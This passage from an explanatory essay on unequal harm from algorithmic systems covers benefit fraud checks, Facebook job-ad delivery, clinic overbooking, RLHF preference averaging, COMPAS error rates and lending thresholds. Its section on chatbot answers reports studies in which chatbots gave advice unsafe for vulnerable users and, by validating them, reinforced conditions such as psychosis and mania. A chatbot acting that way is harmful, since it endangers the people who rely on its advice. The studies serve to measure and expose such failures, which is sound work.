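The objection also concerns only totals. The minority applicants who lose their places are worse off than they would have been under an accurate ranking, and this is a harm to that subgroup even if other applicants gain just as much. Someone studying effects on subgroups can therefore identify harm without first settling whether the total went up.

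### Putting numbers on unequal harm

If the same decision costs some people more than others, a count of errors is a poor measure of harm. The impact function of Brännström and colleagues corrects for this, because its values can differ from group to group. The total harm to a group g is then

H(g) = Σ n(g, c) × i(g, c)

where c runs through the four cells of the matrix, n(g, c) is the number of people from group g in cell c, and i(g, c) is the harm that this result does to one of them. The values can come from user studies, expert knowledge or sometimes direct measurement.

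In their child-abuse example, ambulance staff may flag an injured child, and a doctor decides whether to consult the software and what information to enter. The software combines photographs of the injuries with the patient's history and demographic data, on the assumption that abuse is more common in some groups. The doctor then decides whether the injury was an accident. A false positive can lead to a wrongful accusation, and a false negative can send a child back to an abuser.

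Brännström and his co-authors conclude from this that mixing demographic data into the image analysis will always have detrimental effects. They assume that even in the highest-risk group, most injured children have not been abused. Raising everyone's score in that group therefore leads to more false accusations, while lowering scores in the low-risk groups leads doctors to miss more abused children. This argument identifies who would be harmed by using demographic data, but it doesn't establish that the total harm would rise, because the higher scores would also catch more real abuse in the high-risk group. Whether that is worth the extra accusations depends on the values in the impact function.

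Their practical suggestions don't depend on that conclusion. One is to split the software in two, so that the doctor can see whether a warning comes from the injury or from the family's background. Another is to add a careful human check after a positive result. If the check makes false positives less damaging, the hospital can accept software that flags more cases and misses fewer abused children.

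A hypothetical benefits office checks households for fraud and pauses payments to those it flags. It checks 1,000 households with savings and 1,000 without, and makes the same number of mistakes in both groups.

| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Households checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Harm from one paused payment | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Total harm from wrong flags | 40 units | 400 units |

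A household with savings can pay its bills while it waits, but one without savings misses the rent, pays a late fee and perhaps borrows at high interest. The second group suffers ten times as much harm, even though an auditor would find equal error rates. If the office declared that the check makes equally few mistakes in both groups, there is also no bias.

The weakness of this calculation is that somebody had to choose the 10. Any value above 1 means that households without savings suffer more, but the exact value can matter when the office has to weigh one group's errors against the other's. Suppose a different check would wrongly flag only 20 households without savings but 100 with savings. If an error does 10 units of harm to a household without savings, total harm falls from 440 to 300. If it does 2 units, total harm rises from 120 to 140. The new check does less harm only if a paused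 payment hurts a household without savings more than three times as much as one with savings, so the office only needs to know whether the ratio is above 3.

Adding up harms is also a problem. On this scale, 400 households that each wait a little for their money count the same as 40 that miss the rent, and enough small delays could outweigh an eviction. Brännström and his co-authors call such comparisons inherently problematic and warn of "utilitarian pitfalls". They suggest keeping very different levels of harm in separate categories, so the office might report delays, missed rent payments and evictions side by side. Averages also hide differences within a group. One household without savings may have a relative who can lend it money, while another may have a sick child who needs medicine this week.

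The table also assumes a baseline of zero harm for a household that gets its payment on time. If caseworkers used to pause 60 payments wrongly in each group, the households without savings suffered 600 units of harm before the office introduced the check, so as a group they are now better off by 200. But the check has harmed any of the 40 households whose payments a caseworker would not have paused.

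### Chatbot answers that are safe for most users

Unequal vulnerability matters a great deal with chatbots, because they give similar answers to people in very different circumstances. Advice to eat less is fine for most people who ask how to lose weight but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety rating of an AI model's answer changes when the rater has information about the user. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro everyday questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts and containing no personal details. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model then rated the safety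 of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and once with one.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when rated without a user profile. The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The generic rating therefore slightly understated how safe the advice was for people with plenty of resources.

The researchers then tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves, adding up to five personal facts to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Using the facts professionals considered most relevant instead of those users said they would be most likely to share made no significant difference, partly because the two lists largely overlapped.

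Up to half of the two-point drop may come from the instructions, which allowed the rating model to score an answer one point lower for a highly vulnerable user. No human experts checked the ratings. Nobody acted on the advice, so the study assessed the risk of harm but did not measure any actual harm.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with conditions such as psychosis, mania and depression in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' behavior was significantly less worrying when psychologically healthy simulated users made the same kinds of request. The risk was highest when ordinary support, such as validation, reinforced the user's condition. The simulated patients had instructions to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such failures happen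 in ordinary use.

It would be natural to excuse a chatbot that could not know who was asking, but this excuse often fails. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, describes users who had already mentioned a stomach ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to what they had said, but added no warning or referral. These failures were concentrated among users with chronic illness, medication or mental distress. (The safety ratings again came from an AI model.)

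If a chatbot's declared function is to give sound general information, such answers may well fulfil it. A developer who averages safety over all users will also see little wrong, because vulnerable users are a minority and the advice suits most other users.

### What "unintended" covers

Writers often call the harms these systems cause unintended, but people can know very different amounts about harms they don't intend. In some cases, nobody foresaw the harm. Thomsen points out that a system may use hundreds or thousands of variables, some of which correlate with group membership without the developers knowing it. In other cases, the harm was foreseeable, but nobody looked for it. Before it switched the check on, the benefits office could have asked what a paused payment does to a household with no savings.

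A harm can also be unintended when the people in charge know about it in advance. A common test of intent in philosophy is whether their plan would have failed if the harm had not occurred. If every wrongly flagged household found the rent money elsewhere, the benefits office's check would stop fraud just as well, so the office foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. An office that pauses payments to discourage people from claiming does intend the harm, because its plan works only if the pauses hurt people.

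That a harm was unintended is therefore a weak excuse. According to Diberardino and her co-authors, whether a harm is also a wrong depends partly on what people intended and what they knew. They advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first, and then systematic harms that they can adequately foresee. A foreseen harm can still be justified. A doctor who orders radiation knows that it will damage healthy tissue but has good reason to go ahead. The benefits office would need a reason of the same kind. Once it has seen the figure of 400 units, it can keep paying flagged households without savings while it investigates, or explain why it can't. If it could keep paying them at a reasonable cost but leaves the pause in place, the pause becomes an unmitigated design choice, even though the harm is still unintended.

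## Harm from an objective that is fully met

Many systems have a single target, which engineers call an objective, such as making as few mistakes as possible or reaching as many people as possible on a given budget. Engineers call the search for the settings that best meet the objective optimisation. Most objectives add up results over everybody, so the total can improve while some people do worse.

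### How the best total can leave a group worse off

Suppose an office must choose one rule for 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in group A | 10% | 15% |
| Error rate in group B | 40% | 15% |
| Errors in group A | 90 | 135 |
| Errors in group B | 40 | 15 |
| Total errors | 130 | 150 |

An office that wants the fewest errors picks rule 1. Compared with rule 2, this lowers the risk of an error by 5 percentage points for each member of A and raises it by 25 points for each member of B. Because A has nine times as many people as B, the total number of errors still falls by 20. The office can make this choice even if nobody there dislikes group B or knows that it exists. If the office declared that its rule makes the fewest errors overall, rule 1 performs that function and has no bias.

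If B made up more than a sixth of the 1,000 people, rule 2 would have the lower total. How well the office serves each member of B therefore depends on how many others are like them, even if nothing about that member changes. Rule 2 also does less harm if an error hurts a member of B more than 1.8 times as much as it hurts a member of A.

A group can also lose out because it costs more to serve, even if it is just as large. Say that showing an advert costs 4 cents per man and 5 cents per woman, and an advertiser has $100. A program that must reach as many people as possible spends all of it on men and reaches 2,500. Reaching equal numbers would mean about 1,111 men and 1,111 women, or 2,222 people. (Real prices rise as the cheapest viewers run out, so a real program buys some of both, but fewer from the dearer group.)

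### The specification and the world around it

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) describes how a system can do what its makers specified and still go wrong. It borrows its terms from Michael A. Jackson's theory of requirements engineering, the part of software work that deals with what a system is for. The machine is the software, and the environment is the part of the world where people use it. The requirements, R, state what should be different in the environment. The specification, S, states what the machine must do. The domain assumptions, K, describe the environment as it was before the machine was introduced.

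A system that meets its specification achieves its intended result only if the assumptions linking the two are true. Suppose a careers service wants both men and women to hear about jobs. It uses a program designed to get as many clicks as possible for the money, on the assumption that men and women cost the same to reach. If women cost more, the program can meet its specification every day while women don't hear about the jobs. Testing the program against its specification won't reveal this, because the assumption is about prices, which other companies set.

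Kulynych and colleagues imagine an algorithm that distributes police officers fairly among neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, a fair distribution of officers can still hurt them more.

They also put the problem into symbols. Suppose a well-meaning provider estimates how much each person i benefits from the system's settings θ, and adds the estimates up:

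B̂(θ) = Σ B̂ᵢ(θ)

If B is the true social benefit, θ* the settings that the provider chooses from its estimates, and θ° the settings that it would choose if it knew B, the loss to society is

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

ΔB is negative when the provider misjudges what some users need or leaves out people who don't use the system. Kulynych and colleagues mention the neighbours of Airbnb flats, whose rents can change even if they don't use Airbnb.

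Better information would prevent that kind of loss, but it would not help group B, because the office's count already includes all 1,000 people and records every error correctly. If the true benefit is also a plain total, ΔB is zero and rule 1 is the right choice. So an objective can harm a group by omitting something, or by including everything but ignoring who bears the losses.

### An advert that more men than women saw

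The best-known field evidence comes from Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to run the same Facebook advert in 191 countries. The advert read "Information about STEM careers", and they set it to be shown to men and women over 18. The website first offered at most 20 cents per click everywhere, then raised the limit in 29 mostly wealthy countries where too few people had seen the advert.

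Facebook showed the advert about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was smallest among people aged 18 to 24, where men accounted for 15% more views than women, and largest among those aged 35 to 44, where men accounted for 45% more.

Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of views, compared with 0.131%), which is evidence against the explanation that women were less interested and the algorithm had detected this. This evidence is limited because the algorithm selected which women saw the advert and may have selected the most interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, and the men's and women's answers did not differ significantly.

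Women made up 54% of Facebook's American users and were more active than men, so they were no harder to find there. Facebook's planning tool estimated that an American campaign aimed at people interested in science or engineering could reach 33 million women and 26 million men.

Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether the algorithm had absorbed local prejudice about women's work. They compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, girls' schooling and legal equality, as well as national income. None of these was significantly related to the gap between how many men and how many women the advert reached. This is the weakest of their tests, since the equality index covered only 42 countries. When they counted views instead of people, two of the measures were significant, but in opposite directions.

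That left prices. When someone opens a page, Facebook holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank the adverts:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. If a shop bids more for young women than for young men, and a careers website bids the same for both, the website will lose a larger share of its auctions for young women than for young men.

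Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women, with the premium concentrated between the ages of 25 and 44. In data they obtained from a retailer of items such as picture frames and coat racks, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to put something in their basket, so the retailer had good reason to pay more to reach them. The careers website paid almost exactly the same per click for men and women, about 12 cents. This fits the explanation, because the site paid only when it won an auction, and it could not win the expensive ones.

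The pattern also appeared on other platforms in the United States. On Google's display network, 51% of views went to men and 36% to women, with the rest unknown, although women again clicked more. Twitter also showed the advert to more men than women. On Instagram, only about one view in seven went to a woman, but men clicked more there, so interest may have added to the effect of price.

Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the algorithm's code would not have revealed the problem. A regulator reading it would probably have found instructions to keep advertisers' costs down, which look harmless. The harm depended on how much shops were willing to pay for young women's attention, which the code does not show.

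They then tried to correct the imbalance by running one campaign for men and another for women. Facebook rejected the adverts because its rule against discrimination did not let employers exclude either sex from a job advert.

They call their evidence on prices "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not see the auctions. They also tested only one advert and counted only who saw it, so nobody knows how many women missed a career because they did not see it.

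### Later tests and two rulings

Price only partly explains the skewed delivery. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that Facebook's predictions of who would find an advert relevant also contributed, even when advertisers had asked for a broad audience. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, despite inclusive settings, adverts for lumber jobs went mainly to white men, those for taxi-driving jobs mostly to Black users, and those for supermarket cashier jobs disproportionately to women.

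The choice of objective can change who sees an advertisement. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports a study done with an American state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks that were identical except for their objective. One maximised clicks, and men received 55% of the views that went to people whose sex Google had inferred. The other maximised conversions, which meant people going on to use the website's resources, and men received just under 49% of those views.

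In the first campaign, men clicked more often, while in the second, women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. Corpus and Koenecke suggest this may explain the difference, though they could not inspect Google's system to check. The first campaign was biased relative to the agency's aim of equal reach, even though it followed its set objective of maximising clicks.

Even an objective meant to prevent discrimination can go wrong in this way. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts, Meta agreed to bring the mix of people who see an advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Its system does this by adjusting bids while the advert runs. The settlement's measure is based on the number of views rather than the number of viewers so, as Imana and colleagues point out, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would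 score as perfectly equal between the sexes.

The system was tested with 36 pairs of identical adverts, one run with the system and one without. It worked by the settlement's measure, since the racial mix was more than 10% off target in all 18 tests for race without the system and in none with it. But with the system, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for a hair product advert that would normally go mainly to Black women, both groups saw the advert less when the system was used.

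Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its views went to Black users. This was close to the 60–65% with no correction and far from the 43–44% with the housing label.

In 2025 two European equality bodies ruled against Meta over job adverts. In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had mainly shown "typically female professions" to women, Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The evidence came from tests by the campaign group Global Witness. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

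The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, followed on 10 October. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports its finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination based on sex. The watchdog gave Meta three months to act, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Both bodies treated the pattern of ad delivery as the problem, although nobody had set the algorithm to favour one sex for any job.

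### Clinic schedules that make some patients wait longer

Clinics lose money when patients don't turn up, so some book two people into the same slot. Scheduling software predicts each patient's chance of coming, then looks for the timetable that minimizes a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. This sum is lowest when the patients least likely to come get the double-booked slot or the one right after it.

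In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. They found that the best available scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) shows how a system can fully meet its objective and still cause harm, using an example with five patients and four half-hour appointment slots. Patients *a* and *b* are not Black, while *c*, *d* and *e* are Black and have a lower predicted chance of attending.

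| Slot | Patients | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | *a* | Nobody |
| 9:30 | *d* and *e* | One of them, if both come |
| 10:00 | *c* | *c*, if *d* and *e* both come |
| 10:30 | *b* | *b*, if *c*, *d* and *e* all come |

Suppose *c*, *d* and *e* each have an even chance of coming. Each one who comes will wait 7.5 minutes on average. Patient *b* will wait less than 4 minutes, and *a* will never wait. If the software uses postcode and employment to predict who will come, a punctual patient may get a bad slot because of where she lives or because she is out of work.

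The predictions were accurate, and waiting time was part of the objective from the start. What the objective lacked was any concern for who does the waiting. Shanklin and colleagues compared four changes with the standard method:

| Change | Remaining racial gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every patient as equally likely to come | None | 14% |
| Remove social and economic facts from the predictions | 10% | 4% |
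| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

The third change removes the gap with almost no trade-off and keeps the original predictions. Removing social and economic facts works less well because a patient's record of missed appointments still correlates with race. However, the third change requires the software to use patients' race, which some clinics may be reluctant to allow.

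### Chatbots tuned to average preferences

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then tune the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that this averages everyone's preferences into a single reward model, and that the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels.

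*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The tuned model will be direct, which will suit the 40% poorly. Someone who is also in the minority on length and tone gets a model that goes against her preferences on all three.

To see why strength of feeling matters, suppose the majority would rate direct answers 6 out of 10 and careful ones 5, while the minority would rate them 1 and 9. Direct answers win 60% of the comparisons if everyone always picks her favourite. Yet their average rating is only 4.0, and careful answers would average 6.6. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), call the ratio between the best possible average and the average that a method achieves its distortion. Here it is 6.6 ÷ 4.0, or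 1.65. (Real raters choose less consistently when they barely care, which reveals something about how strongly they feel.)

A tuning method with low distortion can still fail a minority, because distortion compares averages over all users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore calculate it separately for each group k:

distortion of k = average satisfaction of k under its own best fixed policy ÷ average satisfaction of k under the actual policy

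The researchers tested this using ratings that 3,369 people had given four coffees at a public tasting. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, and a program learned from these comparisons how often to serve each coffee. They looked at the whole population and at five overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and having children.

Programs that learned a single policy for everyone produced higher average satisfaction than serving coffee at random, but lower satisfaction for several of the groups. For the worst-served group, distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.28 under the main single-policy method and 1.12 under random serving, so that group would have done better without any learning. A program that could take group membership into account reduced the figure to 1.08.

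Random choice is not generally a good idea. In a second test, with AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", random choice did much worse than the single policy (1.74 against 1.36), partly because two of the answers were false.

The groups whose ratings are used to develop chatbots disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated the answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. If a developer averages such ratings, the result may not match either group's view.

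It is far less clear how much this harms minority users of real chatbots. The closest evidence is from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream White English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts lower. Since a reward model is supposed to predict people's preferences, the loss of accuracy is a bias as well as a possible source of harm. The cause may also be too few speakers of the dialect among the raters, rather than averaging.

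### Does unequal delivery only reflect prices or demand?

Companies can answer the evidence on advertising by appealing to users' interests. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". By this reasoning, if more men than women want to work in lumber, showing both sexes the same adverts would waste money and annoy people.

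This is a reasonable description of some skewed delivery, and few people would object to it for shampoo or golf clubs. It fits the STEM advert badly, since women clicked on it more. It also treats demand as fixed, but in Corpus and Koenecke's two campaigns, demand was higher among men when measured by clicks and slightly higher among women when measured by use of the website. And a prediction about women in general doesn't help a woman who would like a lumber job. She can't click on an advert she never sees, so the platform has little chance to learn that it was wrong about her.

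The argument from prices is harder to answer, because the prices are real. In the $100 example, equal reach means 278 fewer people see the advert. Corpus and Koenecke had the same problem when they split the agency's budget equally between adverts for men and for women. Men still got 52% of the views because women cost more to reach, and the price per view rose for both groups. An agency with a small budget may reasonably ask whether that is the best use of its money.

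The price of a woman's attention reflects what shops expect to sell her. It doesn't measure whether she would make a good engineer or how much she would gain from hearing about the job. A careers service that uses this price to determine who sees its advert is letting retailers make that choice, probably without noticing. Prices explain why fewer women saw the advert, and they are good evidence against the claim that anyone at Facebook meant to exclude them, but the women who missed it are no better off for that.

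Whether to make a correction depends on how much it sacrifices and what is at stake. At the clinic, ending the racial gap in waiting times reduced schedule quality by 1%, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to do it. In advertising the sacrifice is larger and the harm less certain, because most people who miss one job advert can still find the job some other way. The case for correction is strongest when people have no other way to find the job, or when the advertiser is a public body whose purpose is to reach everyone.

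## Harm from accurate scores when groups differ

The clinic's model for missed appointments was equally reliable for townspeople and villagers, but among patients who would have come, it wrongly flagged 40% of villagers and only 10% of townspeople. Better programming alone could not have removed this gap, because when two groups have different base rates, flags that are equally reliable for both almost always produce unequal error rates.

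### The arithmetic of false alarms

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studied software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and worked out how its errors depend on the base rate. Suppose such a tool flags some members of a group of N people as high risk.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the base rate, or share of the group who will reoffend |
| m | the miss rate, or share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag |
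| v | the reliability of a flag, or share of flagged people who will reoffend |
| f | the false positive rate, or share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags |

The group contains pN reoffenders, and the tool flags (1 − m)pN of them. These correct flags make up a share v of all flags, so there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for each correct one. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of these people gives

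f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Now take two groups of 1,000 people. In both, 70% of flags are correct and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

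The tool flags 30% of the people in group 1 who will not reoffend and 7.5% of those in group 2. The same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, but group 1 has one person who will not reoffend for every reoffender, while group 2 has four. The wrong flags therefore affect a much smaller share of the people in group 2 who will not reoffend.

Suppose a court wants a false positive rate of 7.5% in both groups. If flags in group 1 stay 70% reliable, the tool has to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders. If it still misses only 30% of them, its flags in that group have to be 90% reliable, which may require better information than anyone has. The court could instead equalize the rates by raising group 2's to 30%, but the tool would then wrongly flag 240 of that group's members instead of 60. Chouldechova thinks it is best, at least in some cases, to give up equal reliability, for example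 by using a different cut-off for each group.

The same problem affects the many tools that give a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for a fair score. It should be calibrated within each group, its average among people who will reoffend should be the same in both groups, and its average among people who will not reoffend should also be the same in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

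The reason takes only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of reoffenders, just as ten people with a score of 0.3 should include three. So in each group

pN = pN × y + (1 − p)N × x, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

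With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y, and with a base rate of 20%, x must equal (1 − y)/4. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. Their result applies to human judges who estimate risk as much as to software.

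### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

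Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's reanalysis of data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants showed that both sides had their facts right. Records showed that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates differ that much, any cut-off that makes the flags equally reliable must produce unequal error rates. To give Black defendants the same false positive rate as White defendants without making its flags less reliable, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders.

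Differences in age and criminal record explained only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Whether COMPAS is biased depends on its declared function. These data show little or no racial bias if that function is to give scores that mean the same for Black and White defendants, but the tool is plainly biased if it is meant to make equally few mistakes about innocent people of either race. The two sides were testing it against different functions, and no tool can mathematically perform both while base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

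### Why unequal error rates need not be unfair

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against treating unequal error rates as a sign of discrimination. It starts from a rule for detaining defendants before trial. If detaining someone does an amount of harm c and preventing a crime does an amount of good b, a judge should detain anyone, whatever their group, whose risk of committing a crime is above c/b. When preventing a crime does twice as much good as detention does harm, the cut-off is 50%.

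In a hypothetical city, the court knows each defendant's exact risk, which is either 60% or 20%. The north has more high-risk defendants than the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk (detained) | 500 | 100 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk (released) | 500 | 900 |
| Base rate | 40% | 24% |
| Detained, but would not have reoffended | 200 | 40 |
| All who would not have reoffended | 600 | 760 |
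| False positive rate | 33% | 5% |

Two people with the same risk get the same treatment wherever they live, yet the false positive rate is about six times as high in the north. To raise the southern rate to 33%, the court would have to detain about 267 more southerners with a 20% risk, about 213 of whom would have stayed out of trouble, and this would help nobody in the north. The court could instead release most of the north's high-risk defendants, but then more people in the north would probably become victims of crime.

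The same problem comes up for many pairs of groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues on philosophical grounds against measuring fairness by equal false positive rates, points out that base rates differ far more between men and women than between any two races. Few people would want courts to detain low-risk women just to make the error rates match.

COMPAS does seem to treat women unfairly, but for another reason. In Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time for men with the same score. The score therefore overstated women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend taking sex into account, as Wisconsin does by using separate tools for men and women. This would make the predictions more accurate, whereas equalizing false positive rates in the imaginary city would require the court to ignore what it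 knows.

Their objection shows that an error gap alone doesn't prove unfair treatment. It does much less to show that a real tool is fair, because courts don't know anyone's exact risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves stress that calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank that wants to avoid minority customers could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If the residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away reliable minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

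The base rates may also be wrong. Courts observe arrests and convictions, not offences, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, just as predicted cost misrepresented illness in the care-management algorithm. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those arrests depend less on whom the police choose to arrest.

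### From an error rate to a harm

As with the clinic's flags, the harm depends on what people do with them, so Chouldechova attached a penalty to the flag. If flagged defendants get the longest sentence that the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest, the gap between two groups of innocent people is

difference in average sentence = (longest − shortest) × (f₁ − f₂)

If flagged people serve 12 months and others serve none, the innocent people in group 1 above serve 3.6 months on average and those in group 2 serve 0.9. If flagged people instead get a place on a job-training scheme, the same error rates favour group 1. Such a use is realistic because the US federal courts have a risk score meant to guide support and supervision after conviction.

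Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the Broward County defendants, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than White defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who didn't, except in the most serious charge category, which had too few cases to tell. No one was actually sentenced under these rules, so the exercise shows how differences in error rates could lead to unequal punishment, but it doesn't measure harm that COMPAS caused.

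To show actual harm, a researcher would also need to know what judges would have done without the score. The tool wrongly flags 150 of the 500 innocent people in group 1. If judges working alone would have jailed 200 of them, the tool leaves these innocent people better off as a group, but if judges would have jailed only 100, the tool puts at least 50 more innocent people in prison. Chouldechova notes that such tools have been more accurate than professional judgement in a large body of research, so the comparison may well favour the tool. The researcher would also need to know how much a month in prison harms people in each group, since the same error can do more harm in one group than in another.

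Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single cut-off can be best for each community as well as for society as a whole. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so the people who benefit from detaining a dangerous defendant mostly live in the defendant's own community. This is a serious reason to accept the errors. However, an innocent person who is detained benefits little from his neighbours' safety, and innocent people are more likely to be detained in communities with higher base rates.

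### When a fairness rule hurts the group it should help

So far, the groups' base rates have stayed fixed. In practice, a decision can change a person's prospects, and therefore the base rate next time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for bank loans in four steps:

1. The bank sets a threshold for each group.
2. It lends to everyone whose credit score is above their group's threshold.
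3. Each borrower repays or defaults, with a probability that depends on the score.
4. Repayment raises the borrower's score and default lowers it, while people without a loan keep the score they had.

In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. If r is the probability of repayment, the expected change for a borrower is

75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150

A loan helps borrowers on average only if r, their probability of repaying, is above two thirds, or about 67%. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only when r is above 80%. Loans to people with r between 67% and 80% therefore help the borrowers on average but lose the bank money, and loans to people with r below 67% hurt both.

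A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more can push it into either range. Consider a group with 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A loan changes a borrower's score by an average of +52.5 points in the first set, +18.75 in the second and −60 in the third.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score across the group |
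|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +16.1 |
| 60% | +10.1 |
| 80% | −1.9 |

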